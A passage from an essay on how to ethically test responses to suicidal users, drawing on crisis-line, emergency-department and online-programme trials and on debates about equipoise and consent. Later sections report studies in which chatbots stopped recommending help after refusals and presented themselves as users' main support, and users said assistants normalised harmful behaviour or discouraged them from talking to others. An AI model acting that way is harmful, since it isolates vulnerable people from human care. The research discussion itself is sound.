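Randomizing centres also reduces precision. Calls to one centre resemble each other because the same people answer them, so 1,507 calls carry less information than the same number of unrelated calls. The usual correction divides the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls per centre (about 89 here) and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between centres. If ρ were 0.02, a value chosen for illustration, the divisor would be about 2.8, and the calls would be equivalent to roughly 550 independent ones. Comparing each centre's results before and after the course recovers some of the lost precision.

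Trail, Baptiste and colleagues pointed out in *Conducting research in crisis helpline settings* that this remained for years the only randomized trial in a crisis line. They were planning another at Lifeline Australia, to test training in how to talk with male callers. They hold that callers in every arm must get at least the standard service, including emergency help. That makes the arms similar, so any difference between them is likely to be small and the trial needs many calls, which a national crisis line can supply. They also suggest letting callers rate their own state with the phone's keypad, so that the study doesn't depend on a listener's impression.

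The Australian team registered its trial before starting, according to its entry in the national trial registry, ANZCTR's *A randomised controlled trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Engaging Men* (2023). In the first of two stages, the team randomizes individual counsellors to the training or a control group and compares their skills and confidence. Pirkis, Trail and colleagues presented results at an Australian suicide prevention conference in *Engaging men in crisis support* (2026). A gain in counsellors' confidence would not show whether callers fare better.

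### After the emergency department

Emergency departments know their patients' names and can phone them months later, so they can count suicide attempts. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports the ED-SAFE study, which followed 1,376 adults for a year after they came to one of eight American departments with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. Each department first gave its usual care, then screened all its patients for suicide risk, and finally added a second assessment by a doctor, a safety plan, and up to seven phone calls over the following year.

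| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 114 (22.9%) | 0.45 |
| Screening | 377 | 81 (21.5%) | 0.44 |
| Screening, safety plan and calls | 502 | 92 (18.3%) | 0.31 |

Screening alone had almost no effect. The share of patients who attempted suicide fell by 4.6 percentage points between the first and last phases. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.6 points between groups of this size, so the fall is suggestive but short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop in the total number of attempts was right on that threshold. The evidence looks somewhat stronger after Miller and colleagues' planned adjustment for differences between the patients in each phase.

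The main weakness is that the phases happened at different times, so something else may have changed in between, such as the local services or the kind of patient who agreed to take part. Miller and colleagues found no effect of season or of the staff's growing experience, and national suicide rates were steady or rising over the period. The screening phase provides a further check, because a general improvement over time might have begun to show there, but an unrecorded change is still possible.

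The departments also delivered the package poorly. Doctors documented the study's own second assessment for only 17 of the 502 patients. About four in ten patients never took a follow-up call, and only 37.4% of those who took the first one said they had received a written safety plan. If the benefit was real, it may have come from the calls, or even from the voicemails and letters that showed someone was concerned, but the study can't separate their effects.

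The control patients also received more than usual care. In all three phases, researchers tried to phone every patient five times during the year to ask about suicide, and connected anyone at risk to a crisis line. Miller and colleagues think these calls may have prevented some attempts in every phase and so narrowed the difference between them. A deployer running a trial could hardly avoid checking on users in both arms, so it would have the same problem.

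A second ED-SAFE trial accounted for changes over time by having eight departments introduce improvements in a random order, much as Gould had done with crisis centres. Departments that had not yet introduced the improvements showed what would have happened without them. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk*, a review, reports that suicides and suicide-related health care visits fell by 43%.

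Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) compared emergency departments in the American veterans' health system. Some gave suicidal patients a safety plan and follow-up calls, while others gave their usual care. Over the next six months, patients in the first group had 45% less suicidal behaviour, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*, and about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment.

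The review of safety planning for young people calls this a randomized trial, but the hospitals that offered the plan weren't chosen at random. They may have had more enthusiastic staff, better outpatient clinics or less severely ill patients. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in patients' records, but those records don't show how enthusiastic the staff were.

A later trial makes the result more credible because, unlike the earlier study, it assigned people to groups at random. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* assigned 342 people leaving jail to a safety plan with follow-up calls and 313 to standard care. Suicide events, a broader category than attempts, occurred 1.82 times per person per year in the first group and 3.11 times in the second. The 42% reduction (95% confidence interval 22% to 55%) is close to what Stanley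 and colleagues had found, although people leaving jail differ from veterans in an emergency department and the two studies did not count exactly the same events.

The follow-up calls make this evidence harder to apply to an AI assistant. In the jail trial, 98% of the people assigned to the plan took part in the first session and 85.7% took at least one call afterwards. Someone who taps a banner and fills in a plan alone in five minutes gets neither. The studies support safety planning done with someone who stays in touch, and a deployer would have to test separately whether a plan filled in alone helps.

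The veterans' health system extended the programme across its 140 health care systems without waiting for further trials. That may have been the right decision for patients, but once every hospital offers the plan, researchers can no longer compare hospitals that offer it with hospitals that don't.

Researchers can also randomize individual patients in an emergency department. *Conducting mental health studies in Emergency Departments in England* describes how the ASSURED study did this to test a brief psychological treatment for people who had harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. All participants had to give written consent, so the results apply to people who were well enough and willing to give it.

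### Ratings from callers and scores from software

Crisis lines more often ask callers how they feel at the start and end of a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) did this with 1,085 suicidal callers at eight centres. Their suicidal feelings eased during the call and had eased further at a follow-up a few weeks later, though only 35% of them took part in it. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a recent review, found nine studies of phone lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. As with Koko's mini-courses on Tumblr, some of that relief might have come anyway.

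The measured benefit depends heavily on who rates it and what they are asked. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025), nearly 98% of the suicidal callers interviewed said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. When researchers in the 2007 evaluation asked an open-ended question about what had been helpful, only 11.6% said the call had kept them from killing or harming themselves. An evaluation by Mishara and colleagues found that suicidal urgency fell in 16% of users, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%. These studies covered different callers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Grateful people also tend to say yes when asked directly whether a service saved them.

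There are fewer studies of chat lines. The Mishara figures come from *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which describes a trial that trained chat counsellors in motivational interviewing, a way of helping people find their own reasons for change. At the time, only two studies had tested whether chat lines work, and both found that visitors became less hopeless. The trial had a control group but no random assignment, so the two groups' counsellors or visitors may have differed from the start.

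Some services judge calls by outcomes they control, such as whether the counsellor made a referral. In a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in the United States, 84% ended "favourably", meaning that the counsellor had resolved the problem or referred the caller to local care. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, rates the study as having a high risk of bias. Referrals also don't always lead to care. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 654 callers about two weeks after their calls and found that 51.6% of those with a mental health referral had used some mental health service. The figure was 76.7% among those already in treatment when they called and 26.1% among the rest. Reporting only the average would therefore credit the service with appointments that many callers would have kept anyway.

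Nobody has settled whether crisis lines reduce suicide in the population. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* concluded that no study had shown that they do. Gould and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis that pooled 14 studies and found a preventive effect overall. But those studies mostly compared suicide rates in areas with and without a service, or before and after one opened, and such areas and periods differ in many other ways.

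Software can now score far more calls than people could listen to. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) had a team label all 193,257 statements in 476 crisis calls by whether they were part of a suicide risk assessment, then trained a language model on the labels. The model agreed with the human raters almost as well as they agreed with one another about whether a call contained any risk assessment.

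The technique was less accurate on single statements, with an average score of 0.66 on a scale that combines how many of its labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. If those two rates were equal, it would get a third of its labels wrong and miss a third of the true cases. That may be accurate enough for a supervisor to identify a centre that rarely asks about suicide, but not to judge one counsellor on one sentence. Several of the researchers hold shares in a related company. An AI deployer could apply the same technique more easily because its conversations are usually already text, though the score would still measure compliance.

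### From a crisis line to an assistant

Everyone who uses a given version of an assistant talks to the same model, so a badly worded instruction can affect every flagged user on the day it goes live, whereas a crisis counsellor's bad habit affects only that counsellor's callers. This uniformity also makes a trial easier, because a deployer can run two versions side by side and assign users individually, without the loss of precision that comes from randomizing 17 centres. The deployer would still have to check that the model follows the new instruction, as Gould checked whether counsellors used their training. A result for one model may not hold for its successor.

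Guaranteeing everyone in a trial at least the standard service protects people less when that standard is lower. A caller in the control arm at a crisis centre still talks to a trained person who can trace the call and send an ambulance. A ChatGPT user gets a supportive reply and a phone number, and OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police. Mishara's rule for intervening in a call depended on someone listening live who could find the caller. A researcher who reads a transcript the next morning can do neither, so a deployer that wanted such a rule would need live monitoring and somebody to alert.

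People who ring a crisis line have decided to ask for help, and they expect a stranger to ask about suicide. Even so, Gould's counsellors waited until the end of the call to ask whether a researcher could contact the caller, and the team interviewed about half of the eligible callers. Flagged AI users may have come for help with a job application or a short story, so they may find the same questions intrusive, and fewer may answer. Crisis-line studies also leave out people who would never call, some of whom may have told only the assistant.

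## Is it uncertain enough which response is best?

Researchers may normally assign patients to treatments at random only if it is uncertain which treatment is better for them. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise, and they have argued for decades about who has to be uncertain. Under the most influential standard, a deployer could justify testing most possible changes to a crisis response, because experts either disagree about them or have little evidence. It could not justify withholding all referrals from some users, because hardly any expert would defend that, even though there is surprisingly little evidence that referrals from an assistant work.

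### Whose uncertainty counts

The idea goes back to a 1974 book by the legal scholar Charles Fried. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) defines his version as a rule that a doctor may offer a patient a place in a trial only if that doctor is unsure which treatment is better. This rests on the belief, noted in HTA Glossary's *equipoise*, that doctors who do research must still act in their patients' best interests.

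Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that a trial would be nearly impossible to start or finish if equipoise required the evidence for two treatments to be exactly balanced, because the slightest new finding would upset that balance. A researcher who plans a trial usually has some reason to expect the new treatment to do better, and even one who starts out undecided will lean one way after the first few results. Each pair of patients counts equally towards the final result, so a researcher who would feel uneasy about continuing just before the end should also feel uneasy after the first pair.

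Freedman argued that letting an independent committee keep the results secret doesn't solve this, because doctors have a duty to find out what bears on their patients' treatment. He compared agreeing not to look to failing to phone the laboratory for a test result. He used the phrase "counsels of desperation" for other writers' proposals to relax the duty to offer the best treatment, and for one writer's suggestion that only an ethics permitting the conscription of research subjects could justify existing practice.

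Freedman's own solution moved the uncertainty from the individual doctor to the profession. "Clinical equipoise" exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is preferable. Researchers may strongly prefer the new treatment, and even admit they would want it for their own families, as long as they recognise that competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman reasons that good medicine rests on knowledge the profession shares, so a hunch that wouldn't convince colleagues has no special moral authority. It is also largely chance whether a patient meets a doctor who favours one treatment or an equally good doctor who favours the other. But if a researcher's preference is strong and rests on more than a hunch, patients may have a right to hear about it.

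Freedman also required that a successful trial be able to settle the disagreement. This rules out many easy experiments. If clinicians disagree about whether a reply keeps people safer, counting taps on a phone number will change few minds, and people in crisis will have been experimented on for little benefit. *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise* (London, Kane and Kimmelman, 2023) likewise distinguishes two functions of expert disagreement. It ensures that nobody in a trial gets care that everyone considers substandard, and that the trial answers a question worth asking.

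Some critics find clinical equipoise too permissive, because a patient might reasonably want whatever their own doctor thinks best now, whether or not other doctors agree. Evans and London (2006) defended the standard against the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's version of this objection. Others would require both the profession and the individual doctor to be uncertain. *In the Literature* (2004) points out that a doctor who has to judge independently of a divided profession will rely on the same personal grounds that made Fried's standard unreliable.

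For a deployer, the relevant experts are people who study or treat suicidal crises. Equipoise depends on whether these experts disagree, regardless of whether two product designers disagree or a manager is confident in the new version. Freedman wrote only of clinicians, but a deployer would be wise to include people who have been suicidal, because their views about assistants differ from clinical advice in ways that affect several of the comparisons below.

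### Should the rules of treatment apply to research?

In articles published in 2002 and 2003, the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody rejected Fried and Freedman's shared assumption that a doctor's duty to provide the best treatment applies to trials. They argued that doctors treat patients for the patients' own good, whereas a trial produces knowledge for the benefit of others. Trials assign treatments at random and use placebos and extra tests, none of which participants need for their own care. Applying the doctor's duty to trials may also encourage participants to think that someone has chosen their treatment to suit them.

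Miller and Brody would ask whether a trial exploits people. It doesn't if the question is important, the method is sound, participants have agreed, and the researchers have kept the risks as low as they can. The knowledge must also justify any net risk, meaning risk not offset by a likely benefit to participants. This standard would permit some trials that clinical equipoise forbids. For example, a placebo is worse than existing drugs for hay fever, but informed adults can accept a few weeks of sneezing.

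The usual reply to Miller and Brody is that a doctor who enrols a patient in a trial is still that patient's doctor. This doesn't help much when the experimenter is a software company, which was never its users' doctor. The protections that London and colleagues describe still apply, because they don't depend on anyone being a doctor. It is wrong to give a person in crisis a response that all experts consider substandard, whoever runs the experiment.

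Net risk is also harder to justify in this setting than in a hay fever trial. Miller and Brody relied on participants' agreement, which companies running A/B tests seldom seek. A risk that is tiny for each user can also add up. Suppose that a crisis-line banner prevents one suicide attempt for every 10,000 flagged users who see it. Hiding it from 100,000 of them would lead to ten more attempts on average. Few people would accept that to learn whether a banner works, so the two standards will usually lead to the same conclusion for crisis responses.

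### An online skills programme that did worse than usual care

Freedman's distrust of hunches applies even to offering suicidal people more help, because a large American trial suggests that an extra offer can do harm. In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2022) tested two programmes that health systems could cheaply offer to thousands of patients.

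The researchers had good reasons to expect the skills programme to help. It taught four techniques from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who repeatedly harm themselves. Lawson (2025), in *First do no harm*, cites a review of 75 randomized trials that found the therapy effective overall at reducing self-harm. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention* reports that visitors to a website hosting videos the researchers had made for a pilot study described fewer suicidal thoughts and negative emotions while using the site.

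Between March 2015 and September 2018, four health systems identified outpatients who had reported, in a routine depression questionnaire, thoughts of death or self-harm on at least half of the previous 14 days. According to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the systems assigned these patients automatically. Those in the usual-care arm heard nothing about the study. The others received an offer, which they could accept or ignore, through the secure messaging system they already used to contact their clinics.

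In the care management arm, staff regularly asked patients about their suicide risk, recommended follow-up care and encouraged them to attend it. Patients in the skills arm got videos on mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action" (doing the opposite of what a painful emotion urges). A coach sent messages encouraging them to practise. Both programmes lasted up to a year and supplemented usual care, which already included safety plans for high-risk patients, according to The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*.

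The researchers then used medical records and death registers to count self-harm, including suicide, over 18 months. The hazard ratio in the table compares the rate of these events in each programme with the rate in usual care. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Arm | Patients analysed | Patients with a self-harm event | Estimated share within 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) |
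|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | 3.1% | – |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 3.3% | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 3.9% | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The 3.1% comes from the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022). The trial's abstract gives 3.27% for both usual care and care management, which looks like an error because equal rates don't fit the hazard ratio of 1.07.

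So about eight more patients per 1,000 self-harmed after being offered the skills programme. The lower end of the interval, 1.02, is close to no effect, so the true increase could be very small. When Simon and colleagues counted only self-harm that led to death or hospitalisation, the ratio was 1.34, and with a broader definition it was 1.17. Both ratios are above 1, but chance could explain either. The 45 deaths across the three arms were too few to compare.

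Nobody knows why the programme did worse. The risk of self-harm was highest among patients who started either programme and gave up within three months, and lowest among those who actively declined. Simon and colleagues suggested that some patients found such a limited offer disappointing and became more discouraged. That is plausible, but patients were not randomly assigned to decline or drop out. People who were getting worse may have been more likely both to try the programme and to abandon it, while those who declined may have been feeling better.

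Other explanations concern the programme itself. The full therapy combines weekly group sessions with individual therapy, phone coaching and a team that supports the therapists. The trial offered only four of its skills, which The Mental Elf compares to picking a few questions from a validated questionnaire and expecting them to work as well. Although 39% of patients took part at first, only 2% continued for more than nine months. *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Efficacy of a Self-Guided Internet-Delivered Dialectical Behavior Therapy* mentions the view that the trial suffered from an implementation failure. Simon emphasised that the researchers had no immediate feedback, so they could not tell how a message had affected the person reading it. According to a summary from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, presenting these programmes to people who weren't looking for them may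 not have been helpful.

More contact with staff might also have led to more complete recording of self-harm rather than more self-harm. But care management also involved regular contact and had no similar increase, so this is unlikely to be the main explanation.

According to Psychiatric News (2022), Simon and colleagues said the result was not an argument against systematic efforts to identify and address suicide risk. SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that all the patients had access to mental health specialists. The programmes might compare differently with usual care among people without that access.

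Still, the trial is uncomfortably close to what a deployer does. Software selected people by their answers, and they received coping techniques they hadn't asked for. With an assistant, though, the user starts the conversation and the assistant can adjust to each reply, which gives it some of the feedback the trial lacked. The skills programme also attracted more patients than care management did (39% against 31%), so a company that judged the two by uptake would have chosen the one with more self-harm. Without the usual-care arm, nobody could have known that the skills group's 3.9% rate of self-harm was too high.

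In Sydney, 598 young adolescents took eight weekly classes in skills from the same therapy, and 566 others served as controls. The Hospitalist's *Sometimes well-intended mental health treatment hurts* reports that those who took the classes had more depression and anxiety afterward than the controls. An intervention can also affect people in opposite ways. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care*, a review, includes a trial in which, compared with the control arm, the odds of further self-harm were 0.57 times as high for patients with a history of self-harm but 1.32 times as high for those without one. Differences between subgroups often turn out to be chance, but flagged users are a very mixed group, so a deployer can't assume that what suits some of them suits all.

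### Any referral against none

Freedman considered trials of Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy, unethical because no experts supported it, so there was no professional disagreement to resolve. An arm in which suicidal users get no referral of any kind would be unethical for the same reason. Laws in some places also require referrals. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found that all 17 chatbots it tested recommended outside help when a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, almost always in their first reply. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Among respondents to whom an assistant had suggested professional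 or crisis support, 97.9% thought it should do so.

Yet these suggestions show little sign of leading people to get help. In the same survey, people who had received them more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86) or someone they trusted (0.91, 0.59 to 1.39). *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had used an assistant during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the assistant had kept recommending one.

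With only 53 people, a true call rate of up to about 5.5% could still produce no calls. Only four of the 53 had turned to AI while actively suicidal. More than half had never tried a helpline, so the group may have been unusually reluctant to call. The accounts are better evidence of how a referral can feel to someone who doesn't want it. One respondent became frustrated because the assistant "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep.

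Referrals might even increase suicidal intent. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking* (Jacobson, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2020) tracked the later searches of 126,060 people whom Bing had directed to online mental health questionnaires. Visitors to questionnaire sites that referred people to in-person care were more likely to search later for ways to end their lives than visitors to sites that didn't (hazard ratio 1.73).

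The researchers observed which sites people visited but did not assign them, so visitors to different sites may have differed from the start. A site about severe depression is probably more likely to recommend seeing a professional than one about everyday stress, and it attracts people who are more unwell. Suppose that 60% of visitors to sites with in-person referrals were severely depressed, compared with 20% elsewhere, and that severely depressed people made such searches four times as often as others. The search rate would then be 1.75 times as high among visitors to sites with referrals, (0.6 × 4 + 0.4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8), even if the referrals had no effect. These figures are invented, but differences between visitors could produce the whole result in this way.

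The result could also be due to chance. Jacobson and colleagues recorded at least five features of the sites and six kinds of later search. If they tested every combination and none had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance of at least one p-value as low as theirs (0.007), assuming the tests were independent. The finding also concerned referrals to in-person treatment, not crisis lines, and the study measured searches, not suicide attempts. The researchers asked for large randomized trials.

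Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* when they argue that a cold referral to a service the user wasn't looking for could be counterproductive. The cited study is too weak to support much of that argument. Kaveladze and colleagues still want assistants to make referrals, but more gradually and with the user's involvement. Doubts about how well referrals work have thus led to a dispute about how to make them, which a trial could legitimately address.

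### One wording against another

For most changes of wording, nobody has evidence that would convince a sceptical clinician that one version is better. In Australian search advertisements, the word "suicide" seemed to attract some people and put off others, so even informed guesses about wording may be wrong. Clinical equipoise is therefore easy to satisfy here, but a deployer still has to show that the difference between the wordings is worth studying.

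Whether an assistant should suggest contacting a friend may be uncertain enough to test. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose assistants had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49), whereas suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no such association. Naming a familiar person may make it easier to reach out, or assistants may suggest friends mainly to users who have already mentioned supportive ones. A trial could tell these explanations apart by giving everyone the crisis line and also suggesting a friend to a randomly chosen half.

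Some wordings would not be uncertain enough to test. Four in five respondents had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those thought an assistant shouldn't respond that way. Those who got them more often also reported worse outcomes. When participants ranked six possible replies to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, their favourite acknowledged the person before showing crisis resources. Before a trial could include a curt template, someone with relevant expertise would need to defend it, and a company's existing use of the template isn't a defence.

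### Referral alone or continued conversation

This is the most disputed comparison. Those who favour a prompt referral point out that an assistant can't visit anyone and may make matters worse the longer it talks. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 54.0% of people said that an assistant had at least once normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. So did 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 19 of the 21 who had been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. People with and without suicidal thoughts described similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported more harm and more reliance on AI. These are people's own recollections, and being more unwell may affect how someone interprets a conversation, but the results are still a reason to doubt that more conversation is always kinder.

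Opponents reply that ending the conversation is harmful in itself. Kaveladze and colleagues call responses that offer little except a hotline "avoidant" and argue that they serve to protect companies from lawsuits. A teenager who has just told someone about their distress for the first time may take a standard referral as a rejection and not try again. Kaveladze and colleagues propose that assistants act more like the teachers and religious leaders whom some programmes train as "community helpers", by asking directly about risk, staying with the person, and working out together what help is feasible. The paper also suggests legal protection for developers who follow such guidelines. Half of its 14 authors were Microsoft employees while working on it, so they had an interest in that protection.

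Some evidence suggests that assistants have withdrawn from conversations when they should have stayed engaged. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one after another, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. They then rated the replies of OLMo-2-32b, a fairly small model whose code and training data are public. The model invited the client to say more in only 14% of its replies, and by the seventh message it was about a sixth as likely to do so as at the start.

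Judd and colleagues consider this a hazard because a person who has opened up may feel abandoned. They also cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't make people suicidal and may help. But the model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly as disclosures accumulated, and nearly every reply expressed empathy. The study can't show how real users would have reacted.

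The assistants people were using in late 2026 behaved quite differently. In September, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined help up to ten times, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the assistant. Apart from the three chatbots that kept recommending help the longest, all offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. Many stopped recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it all ten times. The researchers tested two versions of five product lines, and in each the newer version stopped recommending help sooner.

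These models didn't withdraw when disclosures were more serious. On average, they kept recommending help through 1.26 more refusals when the simulated user expressed an intention to act than when the user expressed only a passive wish to be dead. Judd's finding about one model from 2025 therefore seems to describe current assistants poorly. A newer worry is that an assistant may replace the help it has stopped recommending. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80 across the 17 models), which community helpers learn not to do.

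Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were both very persistent, but after the user changed the subject, Gemini asked about their safety in 0.7% of its replies and GPT in 90.7%. The Claude models asked about safety in almost every reply after a refusal, though they rarely recommended outside help. The chatbots urged the user to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of those. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety systems that companies add to their apps, so users of those apps may get different responses.

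Users' own preferences don't clearly show which response is best. Varadarajan and colleagues measured how strongly people preferred crisis resources or a handoff over replies that kept the conversation going. The score was +1.30 for people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with them, and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk. This last group was almost evenly balanced between the two kinds of response, although clinical guidelines would favour escalation most strongly for them. Opinion on being connected to a human immediately was especially split, with 21.8% of all participants ranking it first and 24.8% last.

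Ajmani and colleagues offer a possible compromise in which the assistant acts as a "bridge", helping someone get ready to talk to a person. They interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates, who stressed the value of human contact. Of the 53 users who described their conversations with AI, 60% said they had taken a constructive step afterward, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to describe their use of AI may like it more than most users do; 79% of those in the study were satisfied with the conversation. Several of the same researchers wrote the paper on avoidant design, so the two papers don't provide independent support for the idea.

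Few experts who have written about these assistants now defend giving a number and ending the conversation, so a trial arm that did this would be hard to justify. Experts disagree, however, about what should happen after a user declines the referral. An assistant could repeat it, ask what is stopping the user, or return to it later. Nepal and colleagues call the right response an open question and ask for experiments. Koko and the Dutch helpline got conflicting results from addressing people's obstacles, which makes this one of the clearest cases of clinical equipoise in the field. Every arm could still begin with the same referral.

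### Adding a safety plan

Most experts would probably favour offering a safety plan. Kaveladze and colleagues recommend this when the user is open to it, and the emergency-department and jail studies found encouraging results for plans backed by follow-up calls. But a user who fills in a form alone gets something closer to Simon's skills programme, which offered a single component of an effective treatment without most of the human contact.

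The comparison isn't exact, because a safety plan takes minutes rather than months and points the user towards other people. Simon's result therefore doesn't show that a plan made alone is harmful, but it does mean that a deployer can't assume an offer is harmless just because users can ignore it. Clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether the short version works, and about whether to offer it at the height of a crisis or when the person feels steadier. This disagreement is enough for clinical equipoise in a trial that adds a plan to an existing response, even if the deployer's staff expect the plan to help.

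### Alerting a contact

No published study shows whether an alert from an assistant to a relative or friend prevents suicide attempts. The argument for such alerts is that people in crisis often need somebody with them and can't bring themselves to ask. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people why they had turned to AI, the most common reason, chosen by 62.4%, was that they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted, so many apparently had someone who could have helped if that person had known.

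Judging by the same figures, an alert could do harm. A user who chose an assistant to avoid worrying their family may say less once they know it might tell them. Among participants, 21.3% were afraid of what would happen if they told a professional, and one feared that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's during a hospital stay. The person alerted may also be part of the problem. In the accounts collected by Ajmani and colleagues, 40% of the crises began with a painful event in a relationship. One woman's only support was the boyfriend she was having trouble with, and another respondent hadn't come out as LGBTQ+ to hostile family and friends.

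Letting users choose their contact in advance, as ChatGPT does, avoids some of these dangers, but someone who was a good choice when named may later be the cause of the crisis. Crisis lines disagree about whether to involve others against a caller's wishes. Expert opinion is therefore divided enough for a trial. The stakes are higher than with a change of wording, because either a missing alert or an unwelcome one could lead to a death.

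Uncertainty about whether alerts help overall would not justify switching them off for a random half of the users who have already named a contact, because those users have made an arrangement and may be relying on it. A deployer could instead randomize which users it invites to name a contact, and leave the feature available in the settings for everyone else. This trial would measure the effect of the invitation, including whether it makes people more guarded, without breaking a promise to anyone.

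## Is it wrong to randomize users in crisis without asking them?

It isn't wrong to assign replies by chance if the deployer could properly have given either reply to everyone. It can be wrong to hide the test, to take away something users would otherwise get, or to try something on them that they wouldn't expect. People in crisis can't easily object, but a consent form at that moment may keep them from getting help. If the test compares two standard wordings, plain notice in advance and an easy way to opt out are probably enough. If it involves a more surprising step, such as alerting a relative, the deployer should ask first.

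### If either reply would be acceptable for everyone

Suppose a deployer is entitled to give every flagged user reply A without asking, or to give them all reply B instead. If it gives A to a random half and B to the other half, each user still gets a reply the deployer was entitled to give. Users have no less say than in a full launch, for which deployers don't ask consent either.

Randomizing also exposes users to the same average risk as guessing which reply is better. Suppose that one reply leads to serious harm for 30 in every 100,000 users and the other for 20, and the deployer has no idea which is which. If it guesses, it is as likely to be wrong as right, so each user faces an average risk of 25 in 100,000. An even random split gives the same average. But after a test, the deployer can switch everyone to the better reply, whereas if it had guessed wrong, the risk would stay at 30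 in 100,000.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, describe how Pearson Education randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its maths and computer science software. Two versions showed encouraging messages and the third showed none. The company drew public criticism, although apparently nobody had minded the old software, which had no messages either. The students without encouragement attempted more problems, so a company that followed its instincts might well have given everyone the worse version. In slides for a talk of the same title (2019), Meyer said that organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment.

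The argument depends on three conditions: the deployer has no good reason to prefer one reply, both replies are acceptable, and the test can detect a difference between them. The third is easy to overlook. If the deployer in the example tested 100,000 users, it would expect about 15 serious harms in one arm and 10 in the other, and chance alone would typically produce a gap that large. The deployer still wouldn't know which reply was safer, so it would have lost its main justification for the test.

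A full launch also has a safeguard that a secret test lacks, because clinicians and journalists can see the reply everyone gets and complain about it. Users in a secret test don't know that others are getting different replies, so nobody can question the comparison. This is a reason to announce tests, but not to avoid them.

### Do people object to the test or to what it compares?

Many people reject this argument. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. Each participant read about someone who gave everyone A, gave everyone B, or compared the two in a randomized experiment. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly catheter infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. The director either printed the precautions on doctors' badges, put up posters in treatment rooms, or randomly assigned patients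 to one or the other. Participants rated how appropriate the decision was on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

The team found the same pattern, usually weaker, in areas from genetic testing to retirement savings, though not for basic income. It also appeared when a doctor chose between two approved blood-pressure drugs and participants had no reason to prefer either one, and when the participants were health care workers.

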